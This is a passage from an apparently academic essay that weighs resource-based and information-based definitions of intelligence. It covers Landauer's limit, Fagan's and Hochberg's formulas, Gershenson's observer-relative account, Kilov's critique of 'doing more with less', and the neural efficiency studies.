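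They also explain why they don't ask the agent to weigh the resources its own thinking uses. Doing so would take more thought, whose use of resources the agent would also have to weigh, and so on without end. In their account, the agent simply searches until something interrupts it, and to an observer the result looks like a deliberate trade-off between utility and resource use.

### What the default contains

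The calculation above uses an even default, which assumes that the agent knows nothing about which option is better. Suppose another agent's default already gives the better option a probability of 0.95, perhaps because it has seen a map. With β = 1, it chooses the better option with probability 0.98, and its divergence from the default is only 0.02 bits. It does better than the agent with β = 3 and an even default, with less than a thirtieth of the divergence. If its map were wrong and its default gave the better option a probability of 0.05, it would choose that option only 13 percent of the time.

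In the extreme case that Ortega and colleagues mention, the agent already knows the best option and inspects nothing else. The rule counts only the information that the agent adds by deliberating, not what the default already contains. Measuring resource use in bits therefore leaves Lawrence's assumption in place: two agents' resource use is comparable only if their defaults are. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, call the default an "initial" policy, and their mathematics does not require the agent to have used resources to acquire it.

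Divergence is also a poor measure of how hard a problem is. Deciding whether a number is prime means choosing between two answers, so if the default gives both equal probability, the divergence is never more than 1 bit, whether the number has two digits or two thousand. To reflect the extra work, we would have to lower β for the longer number, but β would then describe the problem as well as the agent. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a single parameter can represent every constraint on an agent's deliberation.

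The number of bits does not determine the energy needed to set them either. Ortega and Braun compare four devices that can each store one bit: a molecule in either half of a box, a coin showing heads or tails, a door that is open or closed, and a train facing north or south. Setting any of them to a chosen state fixes one bit, but turning a train around takes far more work than moving a molecule, so each device needs its own conversion factor between bits and joules.

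### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that there is a minimum to this conversion factor. Erasing a bit whose two values are equally likely releases heat of at least

k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At that rate, the 0.24 watt-hours that a median Gemini prompt uses would be enough to erase about 3 × 10²³ bits.

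Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. The memory could have been in either of two states and afterwards can be in only one, so its entropy falls. By the second law of thermodynamics, entropy must rise elsewhere by at least as much, and the heat accounts for that rise. The minimum heat is lower if the bit's value was partly predictable. For a bit that is 0 nine times in ten, it is about 47 percent of the full amount.

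Real computers use far more energy than this limit, about a billion times as much per operation in 2012. A machine could therefore cut its energy use enormously without processing any less information, and the limit barely helps predict which of two existing machines uses less energy.

The limit doesn't apply to every step of a computation either. A step erases nothing if the earlier state can always be recovered from its result. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed how to build any computation out of such steps, but his method records the computation's whole history, so it produces less heat but uses more memory. A computer that runs repeatedly will need that memory again, and *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) notes that resetting memory brings unavoidable losses.

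Even the heat from erasing a bit doesn't have to be wasted. Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits*, describe a particle in a cylinder, where the top half stands for 1 and the bottom half for 0. Pushing a piston down to the middle forces the particle into the bottom half, which erases the bit. If the piston moves slowly enough, letting it back up just as slowly recovers all the work, but if it moves quickly, some of the work is permanently lost.

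The energy a computation loses also depends on how the circuit is built. Condon and colleagues consider circuits that check whether n random bits are all 1. A branching circuit, which compares many pairs at once, irreversibly loses energy in proportion to n. A chain that checks one bit after another loses at most a fixed amount, however large n is, but takes much longer. Both circuits compute the same answer from the same information, and which is more economical depends on whether we count time or energy.

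Working slowly doesn't always bring a device down to the limit. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) counted individual electrons moving in and out of a silicon memory cell of the general type used in most computers. Even with effectively unlimited time, erasing a bit released more heat than Landauer's minimum, and the excess grew as they made erasure more reliable. The extra heat arose because the circuit prevented erasure from starting in thermal equilibrium. Earlier tests of the limit used systems without this restriction, such as tiny particles suspended in liquid.

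The system boundary affects these figures too. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) imagine a system that receives a blank memory of n bits and copies n bits of information about its environment into it. Because the memory starts out blank, the copying erases nothing and can release arbitrarily little heat. This leaves out any energy used outside the system to prepare the memory. If the system has to blank its own memory before each use, it can gain at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature. They therefore treat blank memory as a resource.

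Landauer's limit therefore supports a modest version of the reply that information takes resources. A system with finite memory can't keep replacing old information with new without using energy. But we can't infer from this whether a system that uses less energy for its information is more intelligent. Takahashi and Hayashi offer their bits per joule as a way to report efficiency, not as a universal score for intelligence.

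### Goal-directed work per unit of information

A bolder proposal does define intelligence in physical terms. Fagan (2025), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, uses the ratio

χ = W / I,

where W is the work an agent does towards a goal and I is the information it processes irreversibly, in nats. Irreversible processing merges states that were distinct before, as erasing a bit does. An agent that does 60 joules of useful work while irreversibly processing 20 nats has a χ of 3 joules per nat. If it could do the same work with 10 nats, its χ would be 6.

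To calculate W, Fagan compares what happens with what would have happened if the agent had been passive, so an agent gets no credit for a landslide that was coming anyway. It does get credit for the large effects of small actions, such as flipping a single bit that triggers a large automated process. Two operators might make the same simple decision to press a button, where one button opens a garden tap and the other opens the gates of a dam. If both operators wanted these outcomes, the second has a far higher χ. A mathematician who proves a difficult theorem, meanwhile, may do very little physical work. Fagan says that χ does not directly measure success at a task, but this makes it a strange measure of what people usually mean by intelligence.

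Information appears in the denominator of Fagan's formula, as the resource used. Fagan calls the language of information processing a "descriptive convenience" and says that the underlying physical quantity is entropy production. His proposal is therefore a resource-minimisation account in which the resource happens to be measured in nats. The formula is undefined for an agent that processes nothing irreversibly, because the denominator is then zero.

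### Useful structure

Djordjevic objects that Fagan's ratio measures an agent's effect on the world and not the quality of its internal model. He defines intelligence as a "resource-bounded" ability to build up useful internal structure, condense it and act on it. This ability must make a system more robust and better at predicting and controlling its surroundings in many different environments. Useful structure is the information in a system's internal state about whatever matters to its survival or goals, beyond what its recent observations provide.

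If a traveller memorised the map last year, her memory of the inn's location counts as 3 bits of useful structure. If she has only just read the map at the crossroads, the location adds nothing to what she has observed. Djordjevic, unlike Lawrence, can therefore count remembered information towards intelligence. A traveller who remembers only this map would still have little intelligence on his account, because it would help her in very few environments.

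Djordjevic's toy example with three agents shows why he considers range separately. Storing an irrelevant bit as well as the relevant one did an agent no harm in training. But when he tested the agents in 1,000 environments with different numbers of irrelevant bits, the agent that had learned the rule succeeded in all of them, the one that had memorised every case succeeded in 54 percent, and the one that had memorised noise succeeded in none.

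Djordjevic's definition requires a system's resources to be finite, much as a resource-limitation account does, but it doesn't require the system to use as little as possible. He measures efficiency separately, as the useful structure gained per unit of energy dissipated. A trained system that has stopped learning gains no structure, so its efficiency is zero, but he doesn't conclude that its intelligence is zero.

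Djordjevic thus treats information as basic and resources as a constraint on how a system can acquire and use it. But information counts only if it is useful, and he says physics alone cannot determine what is useful. Someone must specify what the system needs or is trying to achieve, just as someone must supply the goal in Fagan's ratio and the utilities in Ortega and Braun's rule.

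## Accounts that define intelligence by information

Djordjevic's definition refers to resources, but other informational accounts leave them out. Some of these accounts apply to plants, ant colonies or even crystals.

### Transforming information to reach goals

Gershenson (2021), in *Intelligence as information processing*, calls an agent intelligent if it transforms information to increase its "satisfaction". The information may be internal, such as a memory, or external, such as a trail of scent. Satisfaction, written σ, measures from 0 to 1 how fully the agent has reached its goals.

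Suppose a dog is too hot, remembers the shade under the porch and goes there. Its σ might rise from 0.2 to 0.9, and the dog counts as intelligent because it used what it remembered. If a cloud covers the sun instead, σ might rise just as much, but not because the dog used information.

The definition doesn't mention brains because Gershenson wants to compare systems by their organisation rather than their material, and he thinks information makes this possible. Some researchers picture the mind as a processor of symbols and others as a network of simple units, but both pictures involve transforming information. He therefore uses "computer" broadly, for any machine that processes information. He considers Alan Turing's formal model of a computer too narrow for minds because it takes no new input after it starts and gives no output until it halts.

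Insect colonies are his main example of intelligence without a single brain. Thousands of ants or bees each process a little information, and natural selection acts on the colony as a whole. In earlier work he described brains and swarms in the same formal terms and concluded that systems made of different materials need not differ, in theory, in cognitive ability. In practice, brains are much faster and scale better. Speed isn't part of his definition, so a slow colony can still count as intelligent. He also includes plants, bacterial colonies, robots and whole societies.

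### What the observer decides

An observer has to decide what the agent's goals are and where the agent begins and ends. For example, a honeybee that stings a bear usually dies. Stinging lowers σ if the agent is the bee and its goal is survival, but it may raise σ by saving the honey if the agent is the colony. Gershenson accepts this dependence on an observer and concludes that no behaviour is intrinsically intelligent. An action can be intelligent in one context, or to one judge, and not in another.

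This makes the definition flexible, but it also lets two observers disagree without either making a mistake. The definition also does not rank agents, because it only states a condition for being intelligent. One could try to rank them by how much σ rises, but that would favour agents with easy goals. A plant that turns to face the light might go from 0 to 1, while a mathematician who makes progress on a hard theorem goes from 0.1 to 0.2.

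The choice of goal matters too. Gershenson's examples include survival, happiness, power and understanding, and he thinks all of them can be described as ways for an agent to propagate its own information. Legg and Hutter point out that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Gershenson can reply that an observer may instead choose understanding as the goal, at which bacteria would do badly. But this makes the intelligence of bacteria depend even more on the observer.

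### Solving and planning

Hochberg (2024), in *A Theory of Intelligences*, describes intelligence as resolving uncertainty in a way that produces a result or goal. He divides a goal into subgoals and distinguishes two abilities. Solving means gaining information at each subgoal, as when a chess player works out a single move. Planning means choosing a good path through the subgoals, as when the player thinks several moves ahead. His formulas, in words, are:

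- solving = the average, over the subgoals visited, of R × (information gained / information available)
- planning = information available per subgoal on the path taken / information available per subgoal on the best path
- intelligence = solving × (α + β × planning)

R measures how much the information at a subgoal contributes to the whole goal. The constants α and β are positive, add up to 1 and determine how much the path matters. If solving is 0.6, planning is 0.5 and both constants are 0.5, intelligence is 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.45.

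As an example with these values, suppose a customer in a record shop wants one of 4,096 equally likely songs but can't remember its name. The shop assistant needs 12 bits to identify it, since 2¹² is 4,096. She could ask three questions that each have 16 equally likely answers and so offer 4 bits. Instead she asks six that each have four equally likely answers and so offer 2 bits. Because the customer is vague, the assistant gains only 1.2 bits from each answer. If every question is fully relevant, so that R is 1, her solving is 1.2/2, or 0.6, and her planning is 2/4, or 0.5.

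If β were close to 0, the assistant's score would be almost 0.6 whatever path she took, and if it were close to 1, her score would be about 0.3. Hochberg doesn't fix the constants, and he concedes that the weights in any definition with several parts are arbitrary. He compares an efficient algorithm that gives a wrong answer with an inefficient one that gives the right answer. A multiple-choice test would favour the inefficient algorithm, while an examiner who cared mostly about method might favour the efficient one. If a wrong answer means that the agent gained no useful information, Hochberg's formula cannot give the efficient algorithm the higher score, because solving would be zero and so would the whole score, however good the path.

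### The revised formula

Hochberg later changed the formulas. Hochberg (2025), in *Towards a Theory of Intelligences*, drops α and β and no longer averages planning over the number of subgoals. Each subgoal now counts according to its share of the useful information on the best path, and the agent gets credit for the part of that share it gains. This simplifies to

intelligence = useful information gained / useful information available on the best path.

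The table compares the two versions for the shop assistant, assuming she always gains 60 percent of what a question offers and α and β are both 0.5. In the last row, R is 1/3 because a single question covers a third of what she needs.

| Questions asked | Information gained | 2024 score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with 4 answers each | 7.2 bits | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Three with 16 answers each | 7.2 bits | 0.60 | 0.60 |
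| One with 16 answers, then gives up | 2.4 bits | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the 2025 version, asking twice as many questions does not lower her score. Giving up early lowers it in both versions, so both avoid a problem with a plain ratio of achievement to resources used, which can be high for a system that does one task that needs few resources and then stops.

Hochberg's second score adjusts for difficulty by multiplying the first by C/Q, where C is the complexity of the goal and Q is the agent's expected ability at goals of that kind. Suppose C is 12. A novice with a Q of 6 who scores 0.6 gets an adjusted score of 1.2, while an expert with a Q of 24 and the same first score gets only 0.3. This makes sense as a measure of doing better than expected, but it is odd to call the novice four times as intelligent. Hochberg also allows using the same benchmark for everyone, which removes the oddity.

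Outside help raises this second score by improving performance, but lowers it by making the goal easier. If a search engine raised the novice's first score from 0.6 to 0.9 and added 6 to the ability in the denominator, the adjusted score would fall from 1.2 to 0.9. Hochberg therefore doesn't have to decide whether a tool belongs to the system, but he needs a figure for how much easier the tool makes the goal.

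The journal version of the theory, Hochberg's *An Information Framework of Intelligence* (2025), still builds on solving and planning, and still applies the framework to physical systems as well as living things and AI.

### How economy comes back in

None of these basic definitions requires minimal use of resources. Suppose two ant colonies find the same food and raise σ equally, but one sends out ten times as many foragers. Both are intelligent by Gershenson's definition. An observer could make saving energy one of the colonies' goals, which would give the economical colony a higher σ, but the definition doesn't require this. Gershenson discusses the resources intelligence uses only when he explains how it evolves. He says that these resource demands limit how much intelligence is worth having, and that individuals that leave some of their information processing to a group may lose some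 of their own ability.

Hochberg's 2024 formula includes a form of economy, because a longer path lowers the planning term, so the assistant scores 0.45 with six questions and 0.60 with three. This economy is as narrow as ARC-AGI-3's count of moves, since an assistant who spends an hour on each question scores the same as one who spends a minute. Hochberg notes that the formula could include efficiency in solving by dividing the information gained at each subgoal by the time spent there, though working too fast would reduce the information gained.

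In the 2025 version, Hochberg writes that intelligence "is not limited to efficiently reducing uncertainty". An animal escaping a predator needs a fast solution, but many other goals justify taking extra time to be accurate. An agent may also give up some efficiency to explore, or to find a solution that still works when conditions change. Hochberg associates intelligence with greater efficiency on familiar goals and more emphasis on accuracy for new ones. This is almost the reverse of ARC-AGI-3, which rewards economy in unfamiliar games.

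An account can also include plants and cells and still make economy central. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, extend cognition far beyond animals with brains, yet they understand biological intelligence as efficiency in searching a space of possible solutions.

### The library

A library holds far more information than any person, but nobody would call it intelligent. This is a good objection to defining intelligence as the total amount a system knows, a possibility Legg and Hutter raise at the beginning of their paper. It doesn't work against Gershenson's or Hochberg's definition, because books on a shelf don't transform information to reach a goal, and they don't resolve any uncertainty until somebody reads them.

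A system that looks up answers is a harder case. Hochberg describes a computer that stores the solution to every possible goal. It wouldn't need reasoning or creativity, but it would have to inherit or collect the solutions, store them and retrieve the right one. Retrieving an answer transforms information, so the computer is intelligent by Gershenson's definition if the answer helps it reach its goal. A library with a good librarian is also intelligent by this definition if the observer treats the two as one system. Gershenson would have to add a condition about range or learning to object to these systems in the way Chollet objected to his table of video-game moves.

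Defining intelligence by information gained can also lead to the opposite problem, because someone who already knows the answer gains no information. In the earlier example of a crossroads with eight paths, one of which leads to an inn, a traveller who memorised the map last year resolves no uncertainty when she arrives, but it would be strange to judge her less intelligent for this.

Hochberg has a measure that avoids this by comparing an agent with a reference:

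I = log₂ P₁ − log₂ P₀,

where P₁ is the agent's probability of reaching the result and P₀ is the reference's. Let the reference be someone who chooses one path at random, so that P₀ is 1/8:

| Traveller | P₁ | I |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers the map | 1 | 3 bits |
| Remembers half the time | 1/2 | 2 bits |
| Chooses at random | 1/8 | 0 bits |
| Has a misleading map | 1/16 | −1 bit |

The traveller who remembers the map now gets full credit for what she knows. But Hochberg also allows the reference to be the agent's own past ability. If she could already find the inn last week, P₀ is also 1 and her score is zero. The choice of reference determines whether the formula measures what she knows or what she has recently learned.

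### Information and meaning

Shannon designed his measure for telecommunications and assumed that sender and receiver had already agreed on what a message meant, so the number of bits does not depend on the meaning. Suppose two friends agree that a raised blind means "come up" and a lowered one means "stay away", and then swap the two meanings. If the two positions are equally likely, a raised blind carries 1 bit both before and after the swap. A visitor who missed the change would still receive 1 bit but would do the wrong thing.

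Gershenson answers, following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that information gets its meaning from how agents use it. The visitor's mistake lowers σ, so the definition depends on meaning even though Shannon's measure doesn't.

Hochberg includes usefulness in his formula by multiplying the information available at each subgoal by Γ, the fraction that is useful for the goal. If a message contains 1,000 bits and only 10 of them are useful, Γ is 0.01. An agent that extracts 8 of the 10 gets 0.8 for that subgoal, and the other 990 bits don't affect its score.

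Both replies answer the objection by bringing in goals, so somebody must still decide what counts as useful, as with Djordjevic's useful structure. Hochberg also admits that his quantities will be impractical to estimate, especially for living things.

### Crystals

Hochberg's theory includes some things that are not alive. When a mineral crystallises, randomly placed atoms form a regular lattice, which reduces the uncertainty about where each atom is. Hochberg puts "physical intelligence" in quotation marks, but he treats it as the simplest case of intelligence. Where there is no active behaviour, he writes, "intelligence minimally is information gain".

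Most people would say that a salt crystal has no intelligence, but both versions of the formula, taken literally, can give it a score of 1, well above the shop assistant's. Hochberg considers the case in which only one path leads from the disordered mineral to the crystal. The path taken is then also the best path, and if the crystal forms completely, it has gained all the information available. Adjusting for difficulty doesn't help, because that requires a figure for expected ability, and Hochberg says that physical systems don't have abilities as such.

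A less absurd but still debatable case is natural selection, which Hochberg counts as a form of intelligence because it acquires information about the environment and increases fitness. Yudkowsky relied on resources to rank human engineers above natural selection, so an account that ignores resources needs another way to separate them. *Intelligence as a Foundational Capacity of Energy–Matter Systems* (2026) goes further and defines intelligence as a physical capacity to encode, store and transform information. A cliff that bears a glacier's scratches and slowly weathers would seem to qualify, even though it has no goal.

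One defence of this breadth is that intelligence comes in degrees and crystals are at the bottom of the scale, just as cold things like ice still have a temperature. Placing physical systems on the same scale as animals might also help to explain how intelligence began, and Hochberg mentions the hypothesis that such systems created the conditions for life. But we can study the origin of intelligence without calling its precursors intelligent, just as biologists can trace wings back to limbs that couldn't be used for flight without calling those limbs wings. If crystals are to be on the scale, they should at least score lower than people, and the basic formulas don't guarantee that.

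A better response is to add a condition that crystals fail. Hochberg himself says that natural physical systems do not set goals, choose among alternative paths or correct their errors. Requiring choice and correction would exclude the crystal but could still include an ant colony that finds a new route when the old one is blocked. Another condition could be prediction, since nothing suggests that a crystal predicts anything. Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens treat biological intelligence as accurate prediction, which guides behaviour when information is limited.

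Dodig Crnkovic, in *Cognition and Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, distinguishes cognition from intelligence and connects intelligence with solving cognitive problems. In her account, current AI systems can have a derivative, engineered kind of intelligence without being cognitive in the biological sense. The account therefore allows machines to count as intelligent and gives a reason to exclude crystals, which have no cognitive problems to solve.

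Gershenson's definition needs a similar restriction. An observer could say that a crystal's goal is to reach a state of low energy, in which case its σ rises as the atoms settle. He speaks only of agents, but the observer also decides what counts as one. We could require that attributing a goal help predict what the system does when circumstances change. If someone shuts the gate to the porch, the dog will look for another patch of shade, and knowing its goal helps us predict this. We can already predict what the crystal will do from the laws of physics, so attributing a goal to it adds nothing.

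### What "more general" could mean

An informational account might be more general than a resource definition because it covers more kinds of system or because it makes fewer assumptions. Covering more kinds of system is an advantage over theories that take humans as their standard. Hochberg regards this reliance on a human standard as the main shortcoming of current theory. *Intelligence as the Capacity to Overcome the Complexity of Information* (2025) also aims for this breadth, looking for unity among the diverse forms of intelligence.

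An account can cover many kinds of system without defining intelligence by information. Legg and Hutter also want a definition that doesn't depend on particular senses, environments, goals or hardware. A resource-minimisation account can apply to plants, since they use water and energy. Covering more systems improves a definition only if those systems should count as intelligent, so including octopuses makes it better but including every salt crystal probably makes it worse.

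The claim to make fewer assumptions is harder to defend. Removing the requirement to economize from a resource definition already leaves a broader, achievement-only account. Gershenson also drops the requirement of many goals, but adds that the agent must succeed by transforming information. This condition is redundant if every way of reaching a goal involves transforming information. Otherwise, it excludes cases that an achievement-only account would include.

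There is a good reason to exclude some of them. Hochberg points out that a lucky guess at a hard problem may save an animal's life, but it gives the animal no basis for answering reliably next time. The informational condition separates this animal from one that worked out the answer. An account based only on achievement can draw much the same distinction by testing both animals many times, as Legg and Hutter do when they average over chance.

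Hochberg's formulas need more assumptions than Gershenson's definition, including a division into subgoals, a best path and a measure of useful information. Gershenson's definition is closer to being general in both senses, because it applies to almost any system and has few conditions. This is partly because it lets the observer choose the goals and boundary, so two people who apply it to the honeybee may choose differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same sting.

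## Whether people and brains show intelligence by economy

The concept of intelligence comes mainly from people, so a definition by economy should at least fit them. It might fit because intelligent people solve many problems with a few ideas, or because their brains use less energy than other people's on the same problem. Researchers have studied both possibilities.

### Doing more with less

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, reserve the word "intelligence" for a general capacity to learn and solve problems quickly and parsimoniously, "with a minimal expenditure of energy". An intelligent person must also be able to easily adapt concepts and methods to other problems. They call this doing "more with less", as when a mathematician explains a growing number of phenomena with a few basic ideas. Doing "more with more" means adding another idea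 for each new phenomenon.

Their main example is the inverse square law, by which doubling the distance from a source cuts its effect to a quarter. The law holds for gravity, electric forces and the intensity of sound. A physicist who has learned it for one of these can use it for the others with small changes.

A pocket calculator contains many efficient methods for arithmetic, but Krakauer and colleagues do not call it intelligent, because it cannot draw analogies between its methods or adapt one of them to a new purpose. They see a mathematician as much closer to a system that makes analogies but calculates poorly. The calculator's inability to adapt and reuse ideas is a good reason to exclude it, but its energy use cannot be the reason, since it uses far less energy on a long division than a person does.

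Using fewer ideas does not guarantee using less time or energy. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, but predicting the paths of many bodies from it can take an enormous amount of computation.

Krakauer and colleagues also point to how quickly people can learn from instructions. They describe research in which people and monkeys learned two sets of arbitrary pairings between symbols. Through trial and error, both species developed a pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, that let them infer which set currently applied. People given verbal instructions could form the same pattern within minutes, whereas monkeys needed laborious training.

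The instructed people saved time and effort, but the instructor had given them information that the monkeys could not use. They resemble the traveller with a map. They had also spent years learning a language, and whether those years count as resources used depends on the system boundary. Comparing people with each other would be fairer. Krakauer and colleagues also mention research that does this, in which only those who explicitly understood a task reached the correct solution. That supports the importance of understanding, but since only those people succeeded, a definition based on achievement alone would also separate them from the rest.

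### Kilov's objection

Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, objects that this standard would rule out most of what people do intelligently. He accepts that the inverse square law is a real case of doing more with less, but thinks such cases are rare. People mostly draw on a large store of patterns, each learned for a particular kind of situation.

His first evidence is a classic series of experiments on analogy, reported in *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980). Students were asked how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong enough to kill tissue only where they meet.

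Some of the students had first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force but not under a small one, so he splits up his army and sends small groups along different roads to arrive together. The results depended heavily on whether anyone told the students that the story might help:

| What the students had | Students | Gave the solution, at least in part |
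|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| The story in front of them, and a hint to use it | 47 | 76% |
| Three memorised stories, and a hint that one might help | 12 | 92% |
| Three memorised stories, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| Only the relevant story memorised, no hint | 17 | 41% |

The 20 percent is 3 students out of 15, and even that may be too high. Two of the three gave only partial solutions and said they had not considered using the stories, so perhaps only one student noticed the analogy. Poor memory wasn't the reason, since students without a hint recalled on average about 34 of the 43 points in the general's story, and those with a hint about 32.

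These groups were small, but later work supports the same conclusion. According to Pedone et al. (2001), about 10 percent of people in this research typically solve the problem without a story, 30 percent solve it with a story but no hint, and roughly another 50 percent solve it once they receive the hint. In a replication, Bauernschmidt (*Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*) found that students who read a story but received no hint did no better than students who read no story.

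Experts' advantage can shrink or even reverse when a task changes, though one might expect their knowledge of the deep principles of their field to help them. Kilov cites Chase and Simon (1973), who found that chess experts recall positions from real games much better than others do, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces stand at random. When Sternberg and Frensch (1992) made arbitrary changes to the rules of bridge, the more expert players found it harder to adapt. Kilov also describes chess studies in which the same idea solved four puzzles in a row. Experts used it again on a fifth puzzle and missed a better solution, which less experienced players found.

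Expertise does not transfer well between fields either. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture, and neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart cases. Among surgeons, only earlier practice on a keyhole surgery simulator predicted performance on it, while years of practice and the number of keyhole operations did not.

Kilov's explanation is that harder tasks leave less room for general methods. A pocketknife will open a wine bottle, but a corkscrew does it better and is useless for almost everything else. Experts who seem flexible have usually met so many variations that a case that looks new to an observer is familiar to them. He argues that if we call this intelligence in people, we should also call it intelligence in an artificial system made of millions of specialised modules with no unifying principles.

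### How Krakauer and colleagues could answer

Krakauer and colleagues could say that they are defining intelligence, not estimating how often people show it. A definition of courage isn't wrong just because most people are frightened most of the time. This reply is fair up to a point, but if the definition also excludes the play of a chess champion, it is far from ordinary usage and so does poorly on Carnap's first criterion, which is closeness to that usage.

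They could also point to the students who received a hint. The hint said only that one of the three stories might help, and 11 out of 12 students then solved the problem. This fits the claim that people can redirect their thinking after a few words. But the hint also narrowed the search, because the students could test the three stories in turn. Gick and Holyoak note that this would be impractical in ordinary life, where almost anything a person remembers might be the useful analogy.

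The chess results may even support defining intelligence by economy. A memory that stores real positions compactly has to exploit regularities in real games, which random positions lack. Similarly, an ideal code for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten records a thousand flips in about 470 bits on average. If the coin is fair, that code needs about 1,740 bits on average, and no code can average below 1,000. We should expect a system that has become economical in one environment to lose its advantage on random positions, or to do worse than a novice under new rules.

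Kilov could accept this and still have a good objection, because Krakauer and colleagues require ideas that carry over to a broad range of problems, and a chess expert's economy is narrow. The expert also appears economical only if we count the time needed for each move and leave out the years of practice and the memory that thousands of patterns occupy. The evidence therefore counts against treating the use of few ideas as the mark of human intelligence, but it leaves open whether experts save time or effort on the tasks they know.

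Kilov is less persuasive when he suggests that scientists who find one unifying principle after another may just be lucky. He compares them to the few people in a crowd of ten thousand who get fifteen or more heads in twenty flips of a fair coin. He puts their number at about ten, but it is about 207, which would help his argument. Luck might explain who discovered the inverse square law, but the law is just as economical for everyone who has used it since.

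### Neural efficiency

The neural efficiency hypothesis is the idea that intelligent people's brains work less on a given task. It began with a 1988 study by Richard Haier and colleagues, which used positron emission tomography (PET) scans to measure how fast parts of the brain use glucose, their main fuel. People with higher intelligence scores tended to use less glucose. *Neural efficiency as a function of task demands* (Dunst, Benedek and colleagues, 2014) reports that the correlations ranged from −0.48 to −0.84 in different brain areas, and −0.84 is very strong for research of this kind.

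Later studies were less consistent. Neubauer and Fink (2009) reviewed 54 studies that used several kinds of brain measurement. They counted 29 that supported the hypothesis, 16 that supported it only under certain conditions, and 9 in which more intelligent people had more brain activity. Basten (2018), in *Are smart brains really more efficient?*, describes a meta-analysis of 14 imaging studies. The meta-analysis found six regions where activity rose with intelligence and two where it fell. She concludes that intelligent brains "are not generally more efficient".

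Difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. If everyone in a study works on the same problems, the more intelligent people find them easier and may work less for that reason. Dunst and colleagues tested this by scanning 58 people, in two groups with average IQs of 93 and 123, while they completed number series. They gave the lower group easy and medium items and the higher group medium and hard ones, so each group had one set it should find fairly easy and one it should find difficult.

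| Group | Items | Solved | Average time for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower IQ | Easy | 62% | 24.2 seconds |
| Lower IQ | Medium | 48% | 31.5 seconds |
| Higher IQ | Medium | 68% | 25.7 seconds |
| Higher IQ | Hard | 45% | 31.5 seconds |

When the items were about equally difficult for each group, the researchers found no significant difference in brain activity. On the medium items, which both groups attempted, the higher group had less activity in one region, the right insula, but that difference would have disappeared under a stricter statistical threshold. The scanner measured blood oxygen, which is only an indirect sign of energy use, and lower activity in one region doesn't show that the whole brain used less energy.

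Dunst and colleagues conclude that brain activity adapts to how demanding a task is for the person doing it. This weakens the idea that intelligent brains generally use less energy, but it is compatible with defining intelligence by economy. If the higher-ability and lower-ability groups used the same energy on items matched to their ability, the higher-ability group solved harder problems with that energy and so achieved more per unit. The study cannot establish that their energy use was the same, because failing to find a difference among 58 people does not show that there is none.

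On hard tasks, more intelligent people may use more neural resources than others. *Neural efficiency as a function of task demands* discusses a 1995 PET study that also matched tasks to ability, in which the brighter participants used more glucose on the difficult version and the others used less. *Flexible adaptation of task-positive brain networks predicts efficiency of evidence accumulation* describes the same pattern in a wider literature, with abler people using fewer neural resources when demands are low and more when they are high. Perhaps the less bright participants in the PET study realized they would fail and stopped trying, in which case their lower glucose use was not a sign of intelligence.

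Newer work has not settled whether more capable brains use fewer resources. *Nonlinear shift along the sensorimotor-association-axis in brain responses to task performance* (2025) reports that activation during a memory task rose with performance up to about average and fell among the best performers, although one part of the results showed the opposite curve. *Peripheral insulin resistance attenuates cerebral glucose metabolism and impairs working memory* found that, in one group of healthy adults, lower glucose use went with higher IQ, but higher use in several brain networks went with faster switching between tasks and better impulse control.

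### Signals at rest and the energy of thinking

Thatcher, Palmero-Soler and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligence and eeg measures of information flow*, looked at a different kind of economy. They recorded electrical activity from 19 points on the scalps of 371 children and teenagers resting with their eyes closed. From the timing of the signals, they estimated how much information passed between each pair of points. The estimate was lowest in the group with IQs of 120 or more and highest in the group with IQs of 90 or less, especially over long distances. They interpret the lower flow in the high-IQ group as more efficient local processing, with less need for distant regions to compensate.

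A formula based on 42 of these measures sorted children into the high and low groups with 94 percent accuracy when the researchers built it from all but one child and tested it on that child, repeating this for each child. But they had started with 1,368 measures and kept those that best separated the same children, which tends to inflate accuracy. They found 124 statistically significant differences, and chance alone would produce about 68. The children with high IQs also came from families of higher social and economic status.

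Even if the correlation is real, it is hard to infer economy from this study. The children had no task, so there was no achievement to compare with the energy used, and the timing of signals doesn't reveal how much energy they took. *Sleepiness but neither fluid nor crystallized intelligence can be predicted*, a large preregistered study, failed to predict intelligence from the brain's electrical activity at rest. It analysed the strength of different frequencies rather than the flow between regions, so it does not directly contradict Thatcher and colleagues, but it gives reason for caution about resting measures.

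The amount of energy involved is also small. Feehly (2025), in *¿Cuánta energía se usa en pensar?*, reports a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and colleagues, who estimate that the brain uses only about 5 percent more energy on demanding tasks than at rest. The brain accounts for roughly a fifth of the body's energy use, so hard thinking adds about 1 percent to the total. Someone who needed only half the usual extra effort would save about half a percent of the body's energy. Differences in effort look large if we count only the extra energy but almost vanish if we count everything the brain uses, and the studies do not establish which to count.

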